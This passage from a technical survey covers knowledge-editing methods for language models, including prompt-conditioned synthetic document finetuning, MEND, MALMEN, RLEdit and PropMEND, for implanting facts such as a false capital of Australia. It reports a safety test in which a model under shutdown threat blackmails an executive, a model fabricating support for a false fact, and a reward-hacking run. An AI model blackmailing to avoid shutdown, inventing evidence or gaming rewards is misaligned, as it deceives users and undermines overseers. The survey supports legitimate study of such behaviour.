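A model can lower this loss by storing each training fact in its weights, as in ordinary SDF, or by learning to write as though whatever is in the tag were true. Only the second method helps with facts it has never seen. Sutradhar and Roger chose the lowest of the three learning rates they tried because at that rate the model accepted the training facts only with the tag. At the two higher rates, it came to accept them even without the tag.

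Training on documents alone had side effects, including a tendency to mention the tag. The researchers therefore added other examples, illustrated here with the Melbourne edit:

| Text in the tag | What follows | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Melbourne | A news story that assumes this | Teaches the model to rely on the tag |
| The capital of New Zealand is Wellington | A document that assumes this | Stops the tag from becoming a sign of falsehood |
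| Nothing, or no tag at all | An ordinary request, with the original model's answer | Keeps the model's usual behaviour when there is no fact |
| The capital of Australia is Melbourne | A request for help with algebra, with the original model's answer | Teaches the model to leave out an irrelevant fact |

The chat exchanges were important even though they made up only 5.6% of the examples. When the researchers trained on documents alone, their measure of leakage into prompts without a tag was at least 0.56, compared with 0.10 for ordinary SDF. Adding more short question-answer pairs about the tagged facts didn't help, because the pairs contain no reasoning and so the model didn't learn from them to use a fact in a longer task.

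The main run needed about 497,000 documents, roughly the same number as 50 separate SDF runs with 10,000 documents each. The method therefore saves documents only if someone wants to implant more than about 50 facts.

### The belief rate

Sutradhar and Roger's main score, the belief rate, is the share of answers that use the tagged fact without naming the tag or the prompt as its source. Another language model judges this from the answer and the written reasoning before it. For the river question, "The Yarra runs through Australia's capital" passes, while "The provided facts say that the capital is Melbourne, so the river is the Yarra" fails because it cites the prompt. The second answer would pass every generalization test described so far. Sutradhar and Roger count unclear answers as failures, whereas Slocum and colleagues dropped them, so the two studies' scores aren't comparable.

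A model may just be following its prompt even when its answer doesn't mention the prompt. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions for 12 open-weight reasoning models and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. Depending on the model, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 40% to 90% of those cases. In the rest, the model followed its prompt without saying so. A high belief rate could reflect the same behavior.

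The judge can also be lenient. In one answer that passed, the model reasoned that "as per the given account" Mark Zuckerberg created Python in 2015. The question had ended with "based on this account", which pointed the model to its prompt.

### More facts in training

On simple questions about facts not in the training set, Qwen3-8B's belief rate was 0.09 before training. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added only about 0.1. An appendix gives about 0.54 for what appears to be the same 100-fact model, so the gain from the first 100 facts may be smaller.

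Each fact had 100 documents, so adding facts also made training longer, which could explain some of the gain. A separate experiment suggests that training length matters less than the number of facts. With 40 training facts, increasing the documents per fact from one to 500 raised the belief rate on new facts only from 0.21 to 0.32.

The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. Sutradhar and Roger removed test facts that closely resembled a training fact, but the rest still had the same style and kinds of falsehood as the training facts. They therefore also tested 25 human-written false claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER and 25 edits from RippleEdits. On these, the belief rate was about 0.16 after training on 100 facts and 0.6 after 4,000, compared with 0.54 and 0.76 on the generated test facts. The Melbourne edit has the same form as a RippleEdits fact, so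 the lower figures are probably the better guide to it.

The largest model tested, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the tagged facts after training on 1,000 or 4,000 of them. But its belief rate never exceeded 0.2, because it usually named the prompt as its source. That would be good enough for a user who only wants answers that agree with an edit, but it is a poor result for a safety test, which requires a model that doesn't treat the fact as an instruction.

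### Compared with a separate model for each fact

Sutradhar and Roger also trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B with ordinary SDF, each on 10,000 documents about one fact. Slocum and colleagues used four times as many documents per fact, so the comparison may understate what SDF can do.

The prompt-conditioned model performed nearly as well as the separate SDF models on causal questions and Fermi estimates for three of the four categories of fact. It did worse on practical tasks, such as debugging code whose correct fix depends on the fact, mostly because it cited the prompt much more often there.

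Events after the training cutoff were the exception in every test, because a model with no training data about an event tends to attribute it to the prompt. Dating the capital's move to Melbourne after the cutoff should make the edit easier to implant by SDF, but might therefore lower its belief rate with this method.

The separate SDF models also did better in every category on questions that assumed the true fact, such as one that describes New York as lying on the Atlantic coast when the tag puts it in the Himalayas. They also did better when the user twice told the model that it was wrong. In a related test on 80 facts, the prompt-conditioned model still asserted the implanted fact after both objections in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

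When the model does keep asserting the fact after being challenged, it may invent support for it, as ordinary SDF models do. In one example, the tag given to a trained OLMo-2-7B model contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. The user pointed out that, according to Apple's own history page, the company was founded in Cupertino in 1976. The model replied with a Seattle street address and attributed the confusion to a rebranding in 2006.

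### Damage to other answers

Neither kind of training changed scores on three benchmarks of knowledge, science and school mathematics by more than chance variation. The researchers also ran a more sensitive check, Nutter and colleagues' test of whether a model can tell real things from invented ones. The table gives the average probability of "real".

| Model | "Real" for real things | "Real" for invented things | Gap |
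|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Separate SDF, average of 25 models | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The prompt-conditioned model avoided about 70% of the loss, but training on many facts may not be the reason. The tag, which the separate SDF models lacked, may work like the fixed marker that reduced this drift in the tests by Nutter and colleagues, by helping the model distinguish the documents from ordinary use. The added chat examples may also have helped.

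None of these tests checks whether the model still names the correct capital of New Zealand when the Melbourne fact is in the tag. Ordinary in-context editing often fails on such questions. The examples with irrelevant facts might not prevent this failure, because a request about algebra is much easier to recognize as unrelated to the fact than a question about another country's capital.

### Looking for signs of disbelief

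A model's answers can't settle whether it accepts a fact, so Sutradhar and Roger also examined its internal states with the Jacobian lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the lens to find words that a model is ready to output but may never write. The lens estimates how a small change in an internal state would affect the model's current and later output, averaged over many texts, and uses this estimate to turn the state into a ranked list of words.

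One example in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" before the model answers "8", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6".

Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count at the end of the tag, just after the model has read the fact.

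| Model | Fact in the tag | Words for falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Separate SDF | The false fact it trained on | 0.006 |
| Separate SDF | Another false fact | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False, not in training | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |

By this measure, the prompt-conditioned model responds to a new falsehood in the tag much as it does to a truth. Refitting the lens to the trained model gave the same result, so the low count isn't just caused by using a lens fitted to the original model.

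The model could instead have learned not to assess what its system prompt says. A further check gives this some support. The researchers put simple false statements in the system prompt without the tag, where the model had not been trained to accept them. The count still fell, from 1.74 in the original model to about 0.3 after training.

The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and well-practised computations can bypass the states it reads. Gurnee and colleagues studied large production models and don't know how well their findings apply to small ones such as Qwen3-8B. If the count measured disbelief, the model should give up facts with higher counts more readily under pushback, but the prompt-conditioned model showed no such relationship (a correlation of 0.03).

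### Rewarding answers that don't cite the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning to reduce citations further. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it acted on the tagged fact and never named the tag or the system prompt, even in its reasoning, and 0 otherwise. Training also included ordinary requests, for which the model was rewarded for matching the original model's answers, and this preserved the rest of its behaviour.

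The belief rate rose, and on some tests it nearly matched separate SDF. On the FEVER and RippleEdits facts, the rate for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 0.55 to at least 0.74. When the tag contained a news article or policy document instead of a sentence, Qwen3-8B's rate also rose, from about 0.4 to at least 0.69.

These gains are weak evidence of deeper acceptance because training rewards the belief rate directly. A model can earn more reward by accepting the fact more fully, or by relying on the prompt as before but no longer saying so. In one failed run with a higher learning rate, the model reached a belief rate of 1.0 by writing almost no reasoning, which shows that a high score need not reflect deeper acceptance.

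The final tests used different kinds of questions from those in training, but most still scored the absence of citations. The pushback test on 80 facts depends more on what the model finally concludes, and its score improved only modestly, from 47% to 55%. Reinforcement learning made the model slightly worse on questions that assumed the true fact. It did bring the lens results into line with behaviour, as the model now more often gave up facts with more words for falsehood (a correlation of −0.37).

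### A trial in a safety test

Sutradhar and Roger then tried the method for its intended purpose, using Qwen3.6-27B after both stages of training. The model worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. With no added fact, it used the affair as blackmail in 13 of 120 runs. Adding a statement that the situation was real, not a test, resulted in 8 cases of blackmail when the statement was in the tag and 13 when it was in the ordinary system prompt, so the tag had no clear advantage. Even without the statement, the model's output rarely mentioned that the situation might be a test, so the statement had little to change.

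Training had a much larger effect than any fact in the tag. The untrained model used blackmail in 121 of 240 runs, and the trained model in 33 of 240. The trained model's behaviour in this test is therefore a poor guide to the untrained model's, and nothing in the benchmark scores or the entity test suggested such a large change.

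## MEND: an editor trained to turn one gradient into an edit

Sutradhar and Roger trained the model itself to accept new facts, which also changed how it behaved elsewhere. Researchers can instead train a hypernetwork, a separate network that outputs changes to the model's weights. They train it on many example edits, a process called meta-training, and it then turns each new fact into an edit in one step.

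MEND addresses a problem that appears when a model is fine-tuned on a single example. De Cao, Aziz and Titov measured this problem in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2021), using a 110-million-weight BERT model they had trained to judge whether claims are true. Each edit reversed the model's verdict on one claim.

| Method | Edit success | Paraphrase success | Other verdicts unchanged |
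|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the first layer | 100% | 42.2% | 99.4% |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 100% | 95.6% | 87.0% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 98.8% | 82.7% | 98.1% |
| KnowledgeEditor, trained with paraphrases | 98.5% | 95.3% | 98.6% |

Fine-tuning one layer changed the verdict only for the exact wording used in the edit. Fine-tuning every layer also changed it for paraphrases, but a single edit then changed 13% of the model's other verdicts.

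KnowledgeEditor, by De Cao and colleagues, is a hypernetwork that takes the claim, the old answer and the new answer as input, then outputs an offset and numbers that rescale the ordinary gradient. They trained it to make the new answer likely while limiting how far the model's predictions on other claims could move. When they limited the size of the weight change instead, the model kept only 45.1% of its verdicts on other claims, so even a small weight change can alter many answers.

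### One gradient as two vectors

KnowledgeEditor hardly worked on larger models. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND, which transforms the gradient directly. The gradient's size makes this hard. The gradient of a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries, and even a single linear layer that took them all as input and produced two vectors would need about 137 billion weights.

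MEND avoids this because the gradient has a simple structure. The layer turns an input vector u into z = Wu, so its i-th output is

zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼuⱼ.

The weight Wᵢⱼ affects only zᵢ, and a small change in it moves zᵢ by uⱼ times that amount. If δᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to zᵢ, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢuⱼ, or for the whole matrix, ∇L = δuᵀ.

For example, if u = (2, 1) and δ = (0.5, −1), the gradient's rows are (1, 0.5) and (−2, −1). Every entry is a product of one number from each vector, so the two vectors determine the whole gradient. For the large matrix, they have 8,192 numbers per token, compared with 16.8 million in the full gradient. A sentence's gradient is the sum of its tokens' products, and MEND transforms each token's pair of vectors separately.

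The editor joins u and δ into one vector a and passes it through two small blocks:

h = a + σ(s₁ ⊙ (U₁V₁a + b) + o₁)

g = h + σ(s₂ ⊙ U₂V₂h + o₂)

U and V are thin matrices like LoRA's, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Each layer has its own scales s and offsets o, which lets matrices of the same shape share the rest of the editor. Splitting g in half gives a new pair, ũ and δ̃.

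Each block adds a correction to its input. U₁ and U₂ start at zero, so the untrained editor returns the ordinary gradient, apart from a rescaling of u and δ. On distilGPT-2, a very small model, edit success fell from 86% to 27% without the zero initialization and to 2% without the rescaling.

### The inner step and the outer loss

Making one edit is the inner step. MEND computes u and δ for each token t of the edit, transforms them, and applies the result to the weights:

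W̃ = W − α Σₜ δ̃ₜũₜᵀ,

where α is a learned step size for the layer. Meta-training then judges the edited model with an outer loss:

L_outer = c · [−log p_W̃(y | x′)] + KL( p_W(· | x_loc) ‖ p_W̃(· | x_loc) ).

The first term is small when the edited model gives the new answer y to a paraphrase x′. The second is small when the edited and original models make the same predictions for an unrelated input x_loc.

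The weight c sets the trade between generalization and specificity. Suppose the editor could produce either of two updates for the Melbourne edit, with these invented results:

| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Melbourne" after the paraphrase | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| −log of that probability | 0.105 | 0.693 |
| KL divergence on the unrelated input | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Outer loss with c = 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.079 |
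| Outer loss with c = 0.01 | 0.051 | 0.017 |

With c = 0.1, the value Mitchell and colleagues used throughout, training favours update A, which generalizes better. Lowering c to 0.01 makes training favour update B, which disturbs the model's predictions on unrelated inputs less.

Suppose now that the Melbourne edit is one of the training examples. It comes with the paraphrase "Which city is Australia's capital?" and a question drawn at random, "Who painted *Guernica*?" One step of meta-training runs as follows:

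1. The original model reads "What is the capital of Australia?" The loss on "Melbourne" gives u and δ for each token at every matrix that MEND may edit.
2. The editor transforms these vectors, and the update produces a temporary edited model.
3. The edited model reads the paraphrase. If it gives "Melbourne" a probability of 0.30, the first term is 0.1 × 1.20 = 0.120.
4. Both models read the *Guernica* question. If the probability of "Picasso" falls from 0.80 to 0.70, and all other answers count as one alternative, the KL divergence is 0.026.
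5. The total, 0.146, is backpropagated through the edited weights into the editor. Only the editor changes. The model returns to its original weights for the next example.

The editor computes its update from the original question alone, and the paraphrase appears only in the outer loss. An update that works only for the original wording leaves the first term of that loss high, so training favours transformations that also work for other wordings. After enough examples, the editor can apply these transformations to facts outside its training set. MEND therefore needs paraphrases only while the editor is training, whereas augmentation needs new ones for every fact.

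### What MEND achieved in 2021

Mitchell and colleagues tested MEND on some of the largest models publicly available at the time. Edit success here is the average accuracy on the edit prompt and equivalent prompts. The second figure for the GPT models is drawdown, measured as the rise in perplexity on other text.

| Method | GPT-Neo, 2.7B | GPT-J, 6B | T5-XL, 2.8B | T5-XXL, 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
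| Fine-tuning | 55% / 0.195 | 80% / 0.125 | 58% | 87% |
| Fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 40% / 0.026 | 36% / 0.109 | 55% | 85% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 0% / 0.137 | 1% / 0.068 | 3% | 4% |
| MEND | 81% / 0.057 | 88% / 0.031 | 88% | 89% |

The T5 models answered zsRE questions, and no method lowered their accuracy on other questions by more than about 0.1 points. On T5-XXL, plain fine-tuning came within two points of MEND, though it could take up to 100 steps per edit and MEND took one. That result doesn't support the abstract's claim that MEND is the only method that effectively edits models with more than 10 billion weights.

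The GPT results measure a weak kind of generalization. Each edit was a Wikipedia passage with an arbitrary ten-token continuation, and its "equivalents" were the same passage with up to half the text cut from the start and no rewording.

Even the zsRE paraphrases were easy enough for a cache to handle. The cache stores the model's internal state for the edited question and returns the new answer whenever another question produces a similar state. Mitchell and colleagues tested it on BART-base, a model with 139 million weights, where it scored over 99% on zsRE, against 98% for MEND, with the same drawdown. On a harder version of zsRE, MEND scored 66% and the cache 32%.

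Some edits spread too far. After an edit to T5-large made Opel the maker of the Astra, the model still gave the right makers for the Mustang, the Model S and the Wrangler, but it now named Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf. Other edits spread too little. One that corrected who designed the Burj Khalifa worked for "What firm was behind the design for the Burj Khalifa?" but not for the clumsier "What firm did the Burj Khalifa?"

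Mitchell and colleagues attribute the excess spread to unrelated examples that were too easy. A random question is almost never as close to the Melbourne edit as one about New Zealand's capital, so the outer loss rarely penalizes an editor that also changes the answer about New Zealand. Training with harder unrelated examples might reduce the spread.

Meta-training took less than a day on one GPU, even for the 11-billion-weight model. After that, edits took very little time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), the paper that introduced MEMIT, reported that MEND made 10,000 updates to GPT-J in 98 seconds, while ROME took about 12 hours.

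### Merging many edits

To make several edits at once, MEND computes an update for each and sums the updates. On BART-base, edit success fell from 98% for one edit to 89% for 25 and 67% for 125, even though Mitchell and colleagues trained the editor on batches of each size.

Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023) argue in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models via Meta Learning* that the summed updates partly cancel. Take a layer with two inputs and one output. One edit must raise the output by 1 for the input u₁ = (1, 0), and another must lower it by 1 for u₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Applied alone, the updates (1, 0) and (−0.6, −0.8) each make the intended change exactly. Their sum, (0.4, −0.8), changes the two outputs by only +0.4 and −0.4, because the inputs overlap. The update (1, −2) would make both edits in full.

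Tan and colleagues' editor, MALMEN, looks for that kind of update. It keeps MEND's network but uses each token's update Sⱼ only to work out the intended change in the layer's output, dⱼ = Sⱼuⱼ. With the inputs as the columns of U and the intended changes as the columns of D, it then finds the single update S that minimizes

‖SU − D‖² + λ‖S‖².

The solution is S\* = DUᵀ(UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹. The λI term keeps the update small and makes the matrix invertible when there are fewer inputs than dimensions. Like ROME and MEMIT, this method treats the layer as a store of key–value pairs, but a trained network computes the values.

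With 512 zsRE edits to GPT-2, merging by least squares gave 99.7% edit success and 96.1% on paraphrases, compared with 52.2% and 50.7% for summing. With 8,192 edits to GPT-J, MALMEN still reached 99.7% and 92.8%. It answered 25.1% of unrelated questions correctly, close to the 27% that Gangadhar and Stratos reported for unedited GPT-J on zsRE's unrelated questions. For 16,384 edits, MALMEN took 12.25 hours on one GPU including meta-training, and MEMIT took 33.75.

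Tan and colleagues report that MALMEN fails on reversed facts, even though their definition of an equivalent question includes them. For example, they count "Of what country is Beijing the capital?" as equivalent to asking for China's capital. The paraphrases in MALMEN's training ask for the same answer as the edit, so the outer loss doesn't train the editor to reverse facts. The loss also doesn't cover a fact's consequences, which PropMEND's training questions address.

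### Edits made one after another

Merging works when all the edits arrive together. If one edit makes Melbourne the capital today and another changes a different fact next week, the second starts from weights the first has already altered. The editor learned to transform gradients from the original weights W₀. After each edit, the inputs and errors it receives differ a little more from those in its training, and its updates fit the model less well. Li, Jiang and colleagues report in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) that trained editors tended to fail after about 100 sequential edits.

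Li and colleagues' method, RLEdit, trains the editor on whole sequences. At each step, the editor receives a gradient from the current weights, its update produces the next weights, and the following edit starts from there. The loss at step t is

Lₜ + Σᵢ μᵗ⁻ⁱLᵢ + η‖Δₜ‖²,

where L combines a paraphrase term and a KL term as in MEND. The sum covers the previous k edits, with a factor μ below 1 that gives older ones less weight, and the last term penalizes large updates. Li and colleagues call the negative of this loss a reward and the method reinforcement learning. In practice they add up the losses over the sequence and backpropagate the total into the editor, so there is none of the trial and error that the name suggests.

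The table shows Llama-3-8B after 8,000 zsRE edits in batches of 20. Times include meta-training.

| Method | Edit success | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.97 |
| MEND, retrained before every edit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.93 |
| MALMEN | 9.9% | 9.0% | 2.1% | 2.28 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.8% | 81.5% | 29.1% | 6.18 |
| RLEdit | 89.4% | 87.3% | 44.8% | 0.22 |

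The second row complicates the usual explanation that the editor no longer matches the current weights. Retraining the editor before every edit should fix that mismatch, but the model still collapsed. MEND's outer loss also has no term for earlier edits, so even an up-to-date editor can overwrite them. RLEdit's sum over previous edits addresses this directly. The failure isn't universal. On Gemma-2-9B with fact-checking edits, MALMEN scored 94.6% on edits and 91.9% on paraphrases, within a point of RLEdit.

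RLEdit scored 44.8% on unrelated questions, higher than the 38.6% that *HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports for the unedited model. As with fine-tuning on zsRE, the model probably learned the benchmark's style of answer from thousands of similar questions. Li and colleagues didn't test multi-hop questions.

Later work suggests that much of the success of editors like MEND comes from a simpler step, normalizing their inputs. MEND rescales its inputs by a mean and spread computed once, from the editor's training data. Newer editors update these figures after each batch of edits, so the scaling follows the model as it changes. When Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, removed this running normalization from RLEdit, MALMEN and a third editor, *UltraEdit* (2025), all three collapsed. UltraEdit has no trained network and puts the normalized vectors straight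 into a least-squares formula much like MALMEN's, which raises the question of how much training contributes to the other editors.

Ma and colleagues also found that edits worked better when thousands of others had come before them. Their explanation is that more edits give a better estimate of the mean and spread, which makes later updates smaller and less likely to interfere with one another. The proof assumes that the model's drift slows as editing continues, which they could check only indirectly, from the running estimates.

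HiEdit extends RLEdit with a second network that chooses which layers to change for each edit. That network is rewarded for improving on the result of changing all the candidate layers. Wang and colleagues made 8,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B one at a time, changing half the layers per edit. Edit success rose only slightly, from 81.4% with RLEdit to 82.1%, but accuracy on unrelated questions (specificity) rose from 42.7% to 48.4%. When they chose layers at random for a trained RLEdit editor, specificity fell to 30.3%, so the choice of layers matters.

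On CounterFact, the ranking of the methods depends on the scoring rule. Each cell gives edit success, then paraphrase success, after 8,000 single edits to the same model.

| Method | New answer beats old answer | New answer is most probable |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 65.2% / 58.0% | 0.3% / 0.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 73.1% / 66.4% | 11.6% / 4.9% |
| RLEdit | 66.4% / 55.3% | 27.9% / 20.6% |
| HiEdit | 66.5% / 55.7% | 31.7% / 22.4% |

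The trained editors do no better than fine-tuning and worse than AlphaEdit by the usual rule, but they are well ahead by the stricter one. Even then, fewer than a third of the edits would show up in what the model writes. Editing with HiEdit also halves accuracy on CounterFact's specificity questions, from 21.7% to 10.8% by the stricter rule.

### From text straight to weights

Some trained editors from 2025 and 2026 do not start from a gradient. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) trains a small network that replaces the model's internal representation of an entity as the model processes text, leaving the model's weights unchanged. For Llama-2-7B, the network takes up 64 megabytes regardless of how many edits it holds.

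*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) turns a whole document into a LoRA in a single pass. According to *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), the hypernetwork learns in advance to do context distillation, so a new document doesn't need its own training run. For the Melbourne edit, the input could be a news story about the move instead of a question and answer.

*Internalizer* (2026) extends the approach to a model with 284 billion weights, about twenty times larger than any earlier target. With nothing in the prompt, the model predicted 84.9% of the tokens in unseen documents correctly, roughly 22 points more than without the LoRA. This test measures recitation under teacher forcing, so a model could score well on it and still be unable to use what the document says.

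Combining many documents brings back the problem that MALMEN addressed. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that LoRAs from Doc-to-LoRA and a similar system point in much the same directions for different documents, while LoRAs fine-tuned separately are nearly orthogonal. Merging the hypernetwork's intermediate states and generating one LoRA from the result worked better than merging the finished LoRAs.

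## PropMEND: an editor trained on a fact's consequences

MEND's outer loss scores an edit on a paraphrase and an unrelated input. An editor that changes Australia's capital from Canberra can do well on both and still leave the model answering that the Molonglo, Canberra's river, runs through the capital. The first attempt to add questions about such consequences to the outer loss didn't help. A later one, PropMEND, helped a great deal on the kinds of question it trained on and much less on others.

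### An early attempt with entailed facts

*Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models* (Hase, Diab and colleagues, 2023) introduced SLAG, a training objective for editors such as KnowledgeEditor. An earlier version appeared in 2021 as *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* SLAG's loss can include five terms, illustrated here with an edit that teaches a model that a viper is a vertebrate.

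| Term | Example | What the editor should do |
|---|---|---|
| The edit itself | A viper is a vertebrate | Change the answer |
| Paraphrase | Vipers are vertebrates | Change the answer |
| Entailed fact | A viper has a brain | Make the answer follow from the edit |
| Independent fact about the same subject | A viper is venomous | Leave the answer alone |
| Random fact | Chile is a country | Leave the answer alone |

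None of the datasets had examples of all five kinds, so Hase and colleagues tested the terms separately, on models with 125 to 139 million weights. For entailed facts they used LeapOfThought, a set of true/false statements in which the truth of one statement determines the truth of another. Edited models judged 76.4% of the entailed statements correctly without the entailed-fact term and 71.9% with it. Both figures have a margin of error of about five points, so the term may have made no difference. They left it out of the final editor.

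That editor scored 75.5% on entailed statements, up from 58.3% before the edits. Ordinary gradient descent scored 72.5%, which is also within the margin. After ten edits in a row, the editor scored only 50.5%, about the same as guessing, while gradient descent scored 61.3%.

Lack of data may explain why the entailed-fact term failed. The entailments in LeapOfThought hold only when an edit changes the model's judgment of a fact from "false" to "true", and the model already judged nearly all the facts true. Fewer than a tenth of the roughly 9,000 training examples could therefore supply an entailed fact. The researchers repeated those examples more often, but this didn't make the data more varied.

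The term for independent facts did protect other answers about the same subject: on Wikidata questions about people and places, 60.5% of them stayed unchanged with the term, compared with 49.8% without it. The final editor omitted this term too, and it changed more than half of those answers. The model had answered only about 10% of these questions correctly before editing, so most of the changed answers were already wrong.

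### What PropMEND changes in MEND

In PropMEND, Liu and colleagues keep MEND's network, which turns the two vectors that make up a gradient into an edit, but change the losses and the layers.

| | MEND | PropMEND |
|---|---|---|
| Inner loss, which supplies the gradient | The answer only: −log p(Melbourne \| The capital of Australia is) | Every token of the sentence: −log p(The capital of Australia is Melbourne) |
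| Outer loss, which trains the editor | A paraphrase | Questions about consequences |
| Layers edited in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 | Top 3 | Top 12 |

If an edit comes with P questions qᵢ and answers aᵢ, and W̃ stands for the edited weights, the new outer term is

Lₑ = −(1/P) Σᵢ log p_W̃(aᵢ | qᵢ).

MEND's other term, which penalizes changed predictions on unrelated inputs, stays.

Suppose that after a temporary edit, the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to "Melbourne" when given a paraphrase, but only 0.05 to "the Yarra" when asked the river question and 0.20 to "Victoria" when asked which state the capital is in. MEND's paraphrase term is 0.05, so the editor can learn almost nothing more from this example. PropMEND's term is (3.00 + 1.61)/2, or 2.30, so training pushes the editor towards updates that also produce the Yarra and Victoria.

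As in MEND, the editor receives only the gradient of the edit sentence as input, not those two answers. It can lower the outer loss in two ways. Its updates can make the model treat Melbourne as Australia's capital and then recall the river from its existing knowledge. Alternatively, the editor can store the link between Melbourne and the Yarra in its own weights, so that any gradient involving Melbourne produces an update favouring the Yarra. The second way works only for entities and relations in the editor's training data.

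### Results on RippleEdits

Liu and colleagues trained the editor on 3,686 edits from RippleEdits and tested it on 500 others. They edited Llama-3.2-1B, which they had first trained briefly on trivia questions so that it would give short answers. Unlike Cohen and colleagues, they kept questions that the model couldn't answer before the edit, so all the scores are low. The first two columns cover questions whose answers should reflect the edit, and the last covers questions the edit shouldn't affect.

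| Method | Answer appears in the edit | Answer doesn't appear in the edit | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6% | 9.2% | 27.7% |
| Fact in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 76.0% | 7.8% | 16.0% |
| MEMIT | 17.0% | 12.7% | 24.5% |
| MEND | 64.5% | 8.2% | 23.6% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% | 35.4% |

Fine-tuning and MEND taught the model to produce the new object and little else. PropMEND did as well as fine-tuning on answers the model could copy. Of the methods that changed the weights, only PropMEND clearly improved the other answers. On the question type that includes the river example, accuracy rose from 11.0% to 27.7% with PropMEND and fell to 10.4% with fine-tuning. On logical generalization, the type that includes reversals, PropMEND reached 25.0%, compared with 31.9% when the fact was given in the prompt.

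The tie with prompting at 22.4% is less impressive than it looks because this small model makes poor use of a fact in its prompt. It answered correctly only 36.7% of the time even when the prompt contained the answer. A stronger model would probably do much better with prompting.

PropMEND's specificity score is also oddly high, almost eight points above the unedited model's. One new fact can't teach a model unrelated facts about the same subject. The editor seems to have been trained on questions of this type, so its updates may also teach the model patterns that help on the benchmark, such as which answers are common. Some of the 13-point gain on consequences could come from the same patterns.

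### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Many RippleEdits questions depend on facts about obscure people and places that a small model hasn't learned. Liu and colleagues therefore built a second dataset, Controlled RippleEdit, from entities and relations that small models have mostly learned.

Each edit is a short story that links an invented person or company to three real things. In one, Adam Jacobson is born in the United States, spends most of his adult life in South Korea and retires to China. A multi-hop question asks for the currency of the country where he was born, and the matching specificity question asks for that of the United States.

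The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 direct questions about such facts. They kept some entities and relations out of the editor's training to test it on questions it hadn't been trained on. Each cell gives accuracy on multi-hop questions, then specificity to the nearest whole percent.

| Method | Familiar | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0% / 91% | 6.8% / 90% | 10.5% / 87% | 9.1% / 91% |
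| Fact in the prompt | 63.1% / 86% | 59.4% / 87% | 58.6% / 83% | 51.9% / 82% |
| Full fine-tuning | 12.0% / 88% | 9.6% / 87% | 12.0% / 83% | 11.2% / 82% |
| MEMIT | 16.0% / 91% | 16.1% / 90% | 13.9% / 87% | 9.6% / 90% |
| MEND | 12.3% / 87% | 9.9% / 88% | 11.1% / 84% | 10.9% / 86% |
| PropMEND | 64.0% / 94% | 34.7% / 83% | 33.3% / 85% | 17.7% / 86% |
| PropMEND, larger editor and more data | 98.5% / 96% | 42.2% / 89% | 42.9% / 87% | 17.8% / 84% |

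PropMEND matched prompting on familiar questions, but its accuracy fell by almost half when either the entities or the relations were new, and by almost three-quarters when both were. Prompting's accuracy fell only 11 points between the first column and the last, so the unfamiliar questions weren't much harder in themselves.

The last row comes from an editor with 3.4 billion weights instead of 163 million, trained on 30,000 edits instead of 4,000. The researchers changed both at once, so the separate effects are unknown. With both changes, the editor answered nearly all the familiar questions correctly but did no better on questions with new entities and new relations.

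The specificity test is narrow. It consists of direct questions about the same facts that the multi-hop questions rely on, so training on the multi-hop questions also reinforces those facts. That probably explains why specificity on familiar questions rose above the unedited model's. The test doesn't measure whether Adam Jacobson appears in unrelated answers.

### Propagation or practice

With the story in its prompt, the same model answered 63.1% of these questions, which is a rough guide to how often it can combine the two facts unaided. The 98.5% must therefore partly reflect something the larger editor added, not just the model's own ability to combine facts.

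The editor may have supplied the answers. Its training covered 152 entities and 31 relations, which combine into fewer than 700 pairs, such as Malaysia and its capital. Each test edit has four or five questions. If the training edits have as many, 30,000 edits would include roughly 200 questions per pair, and even the smaller training set would include more than 25. With that much practice, the editor could learn to respond to a gradient involving Malaysia with an update that favours "Kuala Lumpur" in questions about a capital. This would be the same shortcut that Shi found in CaKE, but in the editor instead of the training text.

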